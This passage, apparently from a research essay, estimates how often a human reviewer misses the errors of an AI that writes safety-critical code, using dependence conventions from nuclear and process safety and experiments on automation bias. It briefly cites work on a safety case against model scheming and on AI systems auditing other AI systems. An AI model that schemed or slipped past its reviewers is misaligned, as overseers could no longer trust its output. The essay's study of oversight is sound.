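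Planted errors may also be easier to fix than an AI's own. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students who used an AI to write short programs. The system planted a small fault in code that passed the tests and gave students failing code unchanged. Students fixed the planted faults at the next attempt more often than they fixed the AI's own. They knew from the tests that the code was wrong, so the experiment measured repair and not detection. Many of the AI's failures also came from badly worded requests. Still, the result adds to the doubts about using planted errors in place of an AI's own.

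### Between independence and complete dependence

The table lists the results for which both miss rates are available on the same task, ordered from lowest to highest dependence.

| Experiment | Group | Miss rate without AI | Miss rate with wrong AI | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Clinicians | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
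| Kim and colleagues | Moderately experienced radiologists | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians in dermatology | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Hedman and colleagues | Doctors with at least 11 years of experience | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Hedman and colleagues | Medical students | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Kim and colleagues | Least experienced radiologists | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

On the nuclear scale, moderate dependence is 0.14 and high dependence is 0.5. Most of the groups fall between these values, but the medical students and the least experienced radiologists are above 0.5. No group is close to complete dependence.

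Every miss rate, both with wrong AI and without AI, is well above 0.1, the usual figure for an operator who answers an alarm in a process plant. The cases were hard, which partly explains the high values of c. An engineer with q = 0.05 would miss far fewer cases without AI, but c would still exceed 0.1 if a were above 0.053, as it is for every group in the table except one. With a = 0.35, c would be 0.38.

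A value of a from a hard task may not apply to an easier one, because people who are nearly always right may be more confident and give up fewer of their right answers. But good unaided performance does not guarantee a low value of a. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the least and most experienced groups of radiologists each made 19 correct readings out of 30 on the critical spots without AI, yet a was 0.63 for one group and zero for the other.

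### When people catch AI errors

Some reviewers resist wrong AI output well. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the researchers counted 12 cases in which a diagnosis got worse because the pathologist adopted the AI's error. The value of a would be about 0.10 if the pathologists would have been right about all 120 without AI, and about 0.20 if they would have been right about only half. The AI's error rate of 2.3 percent is also much closer to the plant's 1 percent than the error rates in most of these experiments are.

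People may be more critical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, two readers examined each mammogram in turn, and the first was either a person or an AI. When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the second would reach the right decision were about twice as high if the first was an AI. Final accuracy was still lower with an AI first reader (80.8 percent) than with a human one (85.0 percent), because the AI raised more false alarms.

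In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them. This does not show how often radiologists accepted a wrong AI output, because the 86 do not include those cases.

Programmers also give extra attention to code labelled as AI-written. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners who reviewed code written by people, some of it falsely labelled as the work of a language model. The practitioners spent up to 60 percent longer looking at the labelled code, though they did not read it more thoroughly by the study's measure. The code contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many the practitioners found.

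Ghanem expects reviewers to fail together with the AI less often if they record a judgement before seeing its answer. The radiographers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* did this, and wrong AI feedback lowered their accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students. If they were right at least half the time beforehand, a was below 0.10 overall and below 0.20 for students. Participants in the eardrum and dermatology experiments also answered first, but they lost 35 to 40 percent of their right answers. Recording a judgement may help, but it does not guarantee that reviewers will stick to it.

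A direct comparison would randomly assign people to see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements in a randomised trial, and doctors did better with either than with conventional resources. But average accuracy doesn't measure how often the doctors in each group followed wrong advice, so Ghanem's prediction remains open.

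Warnings seem to help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and those warned that it could be wrong took on less of its bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings on 72 physicians with AI training. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points.

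The traffic light was based on the average rating from three language models of different families, so it can warn a physician only about errors that other models detect. They may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted, but an error that all the models would make could get a green light. An owner who adopted this method would therefore need to test it on the AI's own errors.

None of these experiments varied the time available, so they do not show how much c rises under time pressure. In the aneurysm experiment, radiologists at every level of experience read faster with AI, which could leave them less time to notice its errors. But the most experienced group became about 23 percent faster without being misled more often.

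### More code, no more reverts

Evidence from a real workplace seems more reassuring. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there up to April 2026. By then, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company attributed about 90 percent of the changes to AI. Yet the share of changes that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers also did not open more bug fixes than new features. If reviewers had suddenly started missing many obvious errors, at least one of these figures would probably have risen.

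But reverts are a weak measure of misses. Developers can revert an error only after someone notices it, and an error in a shutdown routine might stay hidden until an emergency when the plant needs that routine. Developers can also fix an error with a new change instead of a revert. The share of reverts also depends on both p and c. If better models halved the AI error rate while overworked reviewers missed errors at twice the previous rate, the share would stay the same. He and colleagues caution that reverts and quick fixes do not capture incidents, undiscovered defects or code that is hard to maintain.

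The company's review records are less reassuring. The number of changes more than tripled from early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI came to review 84 percent of changes automatically. However, compared with other changes of the same size, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to approval.

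Human review always misses errors in changes that nobody reads. If the AI's errors were spread evenly across all changes, the 32 percent without human review would alone give a = 0.32, even if AI output never misled a reviewer. With q = 0.05 for the reviewed changes, c would be 0.35. An owner can eliminate this source of dependence by requiring a person to review every change, but only with enough reviewers to do it.

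### Rare errors, long exposure and new models

In most of the experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than it would be at the plant. The deliberate errors affected half of the cases in the physician trials, 12 of the 40 mammograms, and three of the 21 eardrums. With p = 0.01, an engineer reads on average 100 changes for every dangerous error. Frequent errors could make participants more careful, in which case c would be higher at the plant. The deliberate errors could also be obvious enough to make an AI look worse than it is, or too few in a short session for anyone to notice a pattern.

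The sessions were also short. Physicians spent 20 to 30 minutes on the dermatology study, and programmers spent up to an hour on the assertion study. Over months, an engineer could learn what the AI's errors look like, or that checking rarely finds any. Participants in the dermatology study never found out whether the AI had been right, so they could learn neither. Some radiologists in the aneurysm experiment thought having the software's results encouraged complacency.

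People may also check less carefully when no researcher is present. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers, only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Nearly all had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The survey does not give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many bugs the developers caught, but it describes less careful review than most experiments test.

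The models will also have changed by the time anyone uses the results. A better model makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be more persuasive. In the dermatology study, a was 0.08 when the AI's sources seemed not to support its wrong answer and 0.65 when they seemed to support it. A model that became better at finding plausible sources could therefore be right more often and still raise c, because a larger share of its errors would come with sources that seemed to support them.

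## How much pessimism each convention adds to a case for human review

At the chemical plant, the AI makes a dangerous error in 1 percent of its changes (p = 0.01), and the engineer misses 5 percent of planted errors (q = 0.05). The owner does not know c, the share of the AI's own errors that the engineer misses, but could borrow a convention from another industry to account for it. The estimated joint failure probability ranges from 0.0005 to 0.01, depending on the convention.

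### The conventions side by side

The two beta factors in the table are the lowest and highest values the IEC checklist gives for sensors. They are shares of the AI's errors, so β replaces the degree of dependence, a. The last column repeats the calculation for a much better engineer, who misses one planted error in 1,000.

| Convention | c | Joint failure probability | The same with q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
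| Product estimate | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Minimum joint probability of 0.00001 | no effect | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Beta factor of 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| Low dependence | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Operator limit of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.0015 | 0.001 |
| Moderate dependence | 0.19 | 0.0019 | 0.0014 |
| High dependence | 0.525 | 0.0053 | 0.0050 |
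| Complete dependence | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fréchet maximum | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 or 0.01 |

Every row except the minimum joint probability sets a value of c, which the plant multiplies by p. Nuclear analysts, process engineers and equipment specialists arrive at that value in different ways. Low dependence and the operator limit give almost the same result, although one comes from a handbook on reactor operators and the other from a rounded estimate of how people respond to alarms. The choice of level within the nuclear scale affects the result far more than the choice between these two industries.

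The minimum joint probability instead puts a floor of 0.00001 under the result. This is far below the product estimate, so it changes nothing here, but it would matter if the AI improved. With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.05, the product would be 0.000005 and the minimum would double it, as would setting c at 0.1. With p = 0.00001, the minimum would equal the result under complete dependence, and with an even lower p it would exceed the AI's own error rate.

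### A reviewer fifty times better

Suppose that training and better tools cut the engineer's measured miss rate from 0.05 to 0.001. The product estimate falls fiftyfold. Under high dependence, the joint failure probability falls only from 0.0053 to 0.0050, because c cannot drop below the weight of 0.5. Under low dependence, it falls by about half. Under the operator limit, it does not fall unless the owner can justify HSE's best figure of 0.01.

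The Fréchet maximum can fall by more, because q is now smaller than p. If the planted errors are representative of the AI's own errors, the joint failure probability cannot exceed 0.001, so c cannot exceed 0.1, which rules out the results for moderate, high and complete dependence. If the planted errors are of a different kind, the bound stays at 0.01, because the engineer may only have become better at finding planted errors.

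Showing such a low miss rate would also take a lot of testing. By Srivastava's figures, the reviewer would have to catch 2,995 planted errors without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that q is below 0.001. Under high dependence, that would lower the stated risk by 5 percent. The owner would learn far more from about a hundredth as many errors if they came from the AI, because catching 29 of those without a miss would support c = 0.1, which gives a joint failure probability of 0.001.

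### When a convention becomes optimistic

The next table gives each convention's pessimism for three possible true values of c. A figure below 1 means the convention understates the risk.

| Convention | True c = 0.02 | True c = 0.1 | True c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product estimate, with or without the minimum | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Beta factor of 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Low dependence | 4.9 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
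| Operator limit of 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 7.3 | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Moderate dependence | 9.3 | 1.9 | 0.37 |
| High dependence | 26 | 5.3 | 1.05 |
| Complete dependence or Fréchet maximum | 50 | 10 | 2 |

A convention is optimistic when the true c exceeds the value it assumes. If the true value is 0.5, only high dependence, complete dependence and the Fréchet maximum are still conservative, and high dependence only barely. If the true value is 0.02, the same three overstate the risk by a factor of 26 or more. The three values of c differ by a factor of 25, so any single figure high enough for the largest is at least 25 times too high for the smallest.

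The experiments with wrong AI output suggest that the upper part of the range is realistic, at least for hard tasks. At the degree of dependence typical of these experiments, the engineer's c would be 0.38, about twice the value for moderate dependence. At the highest degree they found, c would be 0.65, so even assuming high dependence would be somewhat optimistic.

### What a target of 0.001 demands of the AI

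Suppose the owner allows at most one change in 1,000 to reach the plant with a dangerous error. Dividing this target by c gives the AI's highest allowable error rate. The last column shows how many of the AI's changes auditors would have to examine, without finding a dangerous error, to be 95 percent confident that the AI's rate is no higher.

| Convention | Highest acceptable AI error rate | Error-free changes needed |
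|---|---|---|
| Product estimate | 1 in 50 | 149 |
| Beta factor of 0.01 | 1 in 60 | 177 |
| Low dependence | 1 in 98 | 291 |
| Operator limit of 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 1 in 145 | 433 |
| Moderate dependence | 1 in 186 | 555 |
| High dependence | 1 in 525 | 1,572 |
| Complete dependence or Fréchet maximum | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

The present AI, which errs once in 100 changes, meets the target under the first four conventions. To meet it under the other two, the AI would have to become about five times more reliable for high dependence and ten times for complete dependence. An AI at the limit would pass the audit only 5 percent of the time, so it would need to be more reliable than that in practice. An AI that erred once in 10,000 changes would pass the longest audit about three times in four.

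If the owner already has such an AI, complete dependence is the easiest convention to use, because nobody has to test the engineer. The Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide from the British nuclear industry, recommends this kind of shortcut where it causes no problems. An analyst might simplify the safety case by treating every sealed radioactive source in a store as the strongest one. Aven (2016), in *On the use of conservatism in risk assessments*, likewise accepts that if a system meets its criteria even with conservative values, this strongly supports the conclusion that the real risk meets them too. But if the system doesn't meet them with conservative values, the owner has to decide whether to improve the AI or question the convention.

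### Fixed ratios and fixed numbers

None of the conventions contains information about how well this engineer catches this AI's errors. They differ in what they hold fixed, what the owner must show before using them, and how much a better reviewer improves the result.

| Convention | What it fixes | What the owner must show | What a better reviewer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence | c = 1 | Only the AI's error rate | Nothing |
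| Fréchet maximum | The largest overlap of two rates | That q describes the AI's kind of error, if q is to count | Nothing until q is below p |
| Levels of dependence | The weight a | Why the chosen level fits | Only the part of c above a |
| Operator limit | c = 0.1 | Independence and good working conditions | Nothing, unless 0.01 is justified |
| Beta factor | The share of errors with a shared cause | Answers to a checklist | The part of c above β |
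| Minimum joint probability | The lowest result | A justification only for going lower | Everything down to the minimum |

Every convention except the minimum makes the joint failure probability proportional to the AI's error rate, unless q is low enough to set the Fréchet maximum. This proportionality can fail when training removes mainly the errors that people notice. In the earlier example, such training cut the AI's errors from 1,000 to 145, while the number that reviewers missed stayed at 50. Moderate dependence would have predicted 186 missed errors before the training, almost four times the true number, and 27 afterwards, about half the true number. Complete dependence would have remained safe, predicting 145 after the training.

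### Who should have to prove independence

The main argument for carrying a pessimistic convention over to AI review is that the owner should bear the burden of proof. The owner chooses the AI, employs the engineer and has access to the records, and so is best placed to test whether the AI's failures and the engineer's are linked. A mistaken claim of independence is also hard for anyone else to discover. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) adopts the rule that "unknown is not independent" for audits of AI agents.

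Their work also shows why the owner cannot meet this burden with a list of components. They apply the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems, and grade an auditor by the components it shares with the system it audits, such as the model family, tools and hosting. In one calculation, they assume that 90 percent of the misses by an auditor from the same model family have a shared cause, and that an internal team reports a problem 60 percent of the time. A conventional internal audit then reveals only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect.

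A human reviewer shares none of the listed components with the AI, so the model would treat the two as independent. But Ghanem and Al-Bander call this zero dependence "an assumption of the model, not a fact about reviewers". A list of components does not show which cases are hard for both the AI and the reviewer, or how the AI's draft influences the reviewer.

A related argument is that the assessment itself may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which assessments made in advance proved badly mistaken, and argue that statements of risk should allow for this more explicitly. For the plant, suppose assessors are 95 percent sure that the planted errors represent the AI's own, and assume that the engineer would catch nothing if they do not. The average value of c is then

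0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975,

which is exactly the value for low dependence. With 50 percent doubt, the result would be high dependence. An owner could therefore defend a level of dependence as a statement of how much the assessors doubt their evidence, instead of relying on a handbook's authority.

Critics can fairly object that the burden of proof determines who must bring evidence, not which number applies in the meantime. A lack of proof that two failures are independent does not show that one always follows the other. Whaley and Kelly reverse the burden for whole operator actions in nuclear plants. The burden-of-proof argument is therefore a good reason to reject the product estimate, but it does not justify keeping c at 1 once the owner has relevant data.

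The amount of data needed depends on the rest of the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculates that an argument with seven components needs about 99.3 percent confidence in each to reach 95 percent overall. If the claim that c is at most 0.1 were one of the seven, the engineer would have to catch 48 of the AI's errors without a miss instead of 29, which is harder but still possible.

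### Evidence that expires with the model

Even good data on one model may not apply to its successor. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises this concern about a safety case that depends on what a model cannot do, because the developer is working to add many of the underlying abilities. The reviewers recommend that a safety case explain which observations would make it invalid. They also describe how over-reliance on one model could weaken people's defences against the next. At the plant, c might rise after an update simply because the engineer had come to trust the previous model.

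Srivastava proposes rules for when evidence expires. For a claim that depends critically on the model, a small patch requires someone to confirm that the evidence still holds, a minor update requires a new test, and a major update invalidates the evidence and leaves the claim unresolved again. These are illustrative defaults without data behind them, and they do not cover the gradual effect of many small patches. Still, an owner who adopted them would need some value of c to use after every major update.

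New data on how well a reviewer catches the AI's errors could take a long time to collect, and longer as the AI improves. If the engineer reads 40 changes a day and the AI errs on 1 percent of them, 29 errors take about 73 working days to accumulate. If a new model errs on only 0.1 percent, they take almost three years, and the plant will probably have changed models again by then.

But the same update also invalidates the estimate of p, on which complete dependence relies entirely. Before releasing a new model, the owner could have it redraft thousands of old changes instead of waiting for errors to occur in daily work. The owner would then find the dangerous errors by other means and mix them into the engineer's normal workload. This would be laborious, and the auditors might overlook the same errors as the engineer, but it could shorten the wait from years to weeks. The case for a pessimistic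 convention is therefore strongest between a new model's release and the end of such a test.

### An alarm compared with a review

The operator limit is an imperfect fit for code review. Both concern a person who acts as a safeguard, but an alarm tells the operator that something is wrong. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot lists what must go right for the operator's response to work: the instrument must work, the alarm must sound, and the operator must know what to do and do it correctly. In a code review, no instrument detects the dangerous change, so the engineer has to find it herself among changes that all look plausible.

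Alarm operators and code reviewers also differ in how they are expected to respond. For alarms with a safety role, HSE cites industry guidance that operators should be trained to follow a written procedure that is "simple, obvious and invariant". The alarm should stand out from others and stay visible while it is active, and the company should state and verify the operator's workload. A reviewer who suspects a misplaced condition has no such procedure, because the right correction depends on what the code was meant to do.

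The number of demands also matters. HSE classes a safety system as low-demand if it has to act no more than once a year. At 40 changes a day and 250 working days a year, the engineer reads 10,000 changes, of which about 100 contain a dangerous error. A failure probability of 0.1 would let about ten of those through every year. For an alarm needed once a year, the same probability would mean one failure in ten years. An owner who borrows 0.1 should therefore also work out how many failures a year it implies.

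*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* describes a claimed failure probability of 0.1 as inappropriate for operators who face nuisance alarms and floods of alarms without response procedures. The engineer reads ninety-nine safe changes for every dangerous one, which could have a similar effect on attention. The paper recommends at least 0.5 for an unproven alarm system, and that may be a closer match for an untested review. Using 0.5 at the plant would give 0.005, almost the same as assuming high dependence.

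In some respects, though, answering an alarm is harder than doing a review. The Process Improvement Institute (2011) points out that people who answer alarms almost always have other tasks under way, and that nobody can predict what state the rest of the process will be in. An engineer reviewing code can make the review her only task, reread difficult passages, or run the code on a simulator before anyone depends on it. She may also have hours to respond rather than the minutes an operator has. If the owner gives her that time and the tools to use it, her miss rate could be well below 0.1.

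These differences do not settle whether c is above or below 0.1, but they remove the reason for assuming 0.1 without a test. Process companies disagree on the figure even for alarms. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some allow a factor of 100, which would give 0.0001 at the plant. The limit would be more useful as a cap on what an owner may claim after testing. An engineer with excellent results would still get credit for stopping no more than nine errors in ten.

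### Ignorance is seldom total

Owners usually know something about the engineer, such as which errors she catches reliably and how similar reviewers have performed, but assuming complete dependence ignores this knowledge. *On the use of conservatism in risk assessments* concludes that a conservative policy has severe shortcomings and that analysts should instead use their best judgements, together with sensitivity analysis and an assessment of how strong their knowledge is. For the plant, this might mean reporting 0.001 as the best estimate, along with 0.0002 for c = 0.02 and 0.005 for c = 0.5.

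A regulator could answer that nobody can check a best judgement about c. The experiments on reviewers are only a rough guide to how an engineer who meets two dangerous errors a week would perform. An owner who wants approval also has a reason to prefer the lower estimates.

But the worst-case method can also use partial knowledge. When the plant's analysts had a firm limit on c for four-fifths of the AI's errors and assumed c = 1 for the rest, the bound fell from 0.01 to 0.00216. The objection therefore applies to assuming c = 1 for every error, but not to assuming it only for errors where no limit is known.

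### What happens to a review that earns no credit

If c is fixed at 1, managers can halve the time for each review, or abolish reviews, without changing any number in the safety case. If the true c were 0.1, abolishing reviews would raise the actual joint failure probability tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, while the stated probability stayed at 0.01.

The Safety Directors Forum gives examples of how excessive caution can misdirect effort. At one nuclear site, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, and the site installed an interlock to keep people out. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened, because the radiation was too weak to trigger the interlock or to concern the operators. A cautious analysis can also require extra maintenance that exposes workers to more radiation than the accident risk justifies. An owner who devotes everything to reducing p, because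 only p counts, could make a similar mistake.

A regulator could prevent this by requiring a qualified engineer to review every change, whether or not the review earns credit in the calculation. Nuclear plants already do something comparable. Presley and colleagues expect plants to use performance monitoring and extra layers of defence to deal with the organisational weaknesses missing from risk models.

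Such a rule would keep the review, but the review might not stay effective. Srivastava's scheme requires a test before a review earns credit, but an uncredited review needs no test. The owner could go years without learning c, and the lack of data would seem to justify assuming complete dependence. Offering credit in return for measurement avoids this. The owner would start at c = 1 and could lower it as results came in on how the engineer handles the AI's own errors.

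### Pessimism on top of pessimism

A safety case usually contains several uncertain numbers, and each analyst may add a margin to their own. The Safety Directors Forum warns that these margins multiply, so three inputs that are each ten times too high give a result 1,000 times too high. One nuclear operator routinely calculated both worst-case and best-estimate radiation doses, which differed by a factor of about 200. When it reviewed the best estimates, it found they were already appropriately conservative. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, adds that attempts at reasonable caution can become extreme faster than even expert analysts realise.

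At the plant, suppose that c is really 0.1 and that one in ten dangerous changes that get through causes harm. With p = 0.01, the probability of harm is 0.0001 per change. A cautious analyst might use 0.017 for p, the upper confidence limit from an audit of 1,000 changes, then assume high dependence, and then assume that every missed error causes harm. The result is

0.017 × 0.525 × 1 = 0.0089,

which is 89 times the true figure, although each assumption is easy to defend.

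Some of these margins may count the same problem twice. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, caution nuclear analysts against letting one influence worsen several ratings. If a task takes a long time because it is complex, the analyst should not normally penalise both the complexity and the shortage of time. Similarly, if tangled code has already raised the engineer's measured miss rate, an analyst who also chooses a higher level of dependence because of that code should check that the two adjustments reflect different effects.

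Stacking can also occur within the estimate of c. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) models engineers who check safety analyses drafted by AI. It assumes that the draft narrows the range of failures they consider to 80 percent of normal, and that they keep 30 percent of their effort for independent exploration, retain 70 percent of the findings that disagree with the AI, and have 60 percent of the usual time. Multiplying these values leaves an engineer with about a tenth of her normal chance of finding something the AI missed. In the terms used for the plant, the degree of dependence would be 0.90, higher than in any of the experiments on reviewers. The result could be right, but it comes from four assumed values, and modest changes in each would alter it considerably.

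More seriously, pessimism can hide which errors matter most. For the two classes of AI error described earlier, suppose that unit errors have a probability of 0.008 and a true c of 0.02, while all other errors have a probability of 0.002 and a true c of 0.5.

| Class of error | True joint failure probability | With c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit errors | 0.00016 | 0.008 |
| All other errors | 0.001 | 0.002 |

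Errors other than unit errors cause about six times as many joint failures as unit errors do. But assuming complete dependence makes unit errors look four times as important as the others. An owner who relied on that assumption would work on unit errors, which the engineer already catches.

Analysts can reduce the distortion without giving up caution. According to the Safety DirectorsForum, using bounding values for one or two inputs and average values for the rest can give a result close to the true 95th percentile. If the plant's analyst kept high dependence but used best estimates for the other two numbers, the probability of harm would be 0.000525, which is about five times the true figure instead of 89 times. The guide still requires overall conservatism when engineers analyse the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand, and it warns against using averages where a small change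 could make the outcome much worse. To rank the errors, however, the owner needs best estimates of c for each class, even if the approval decision uses a bound.
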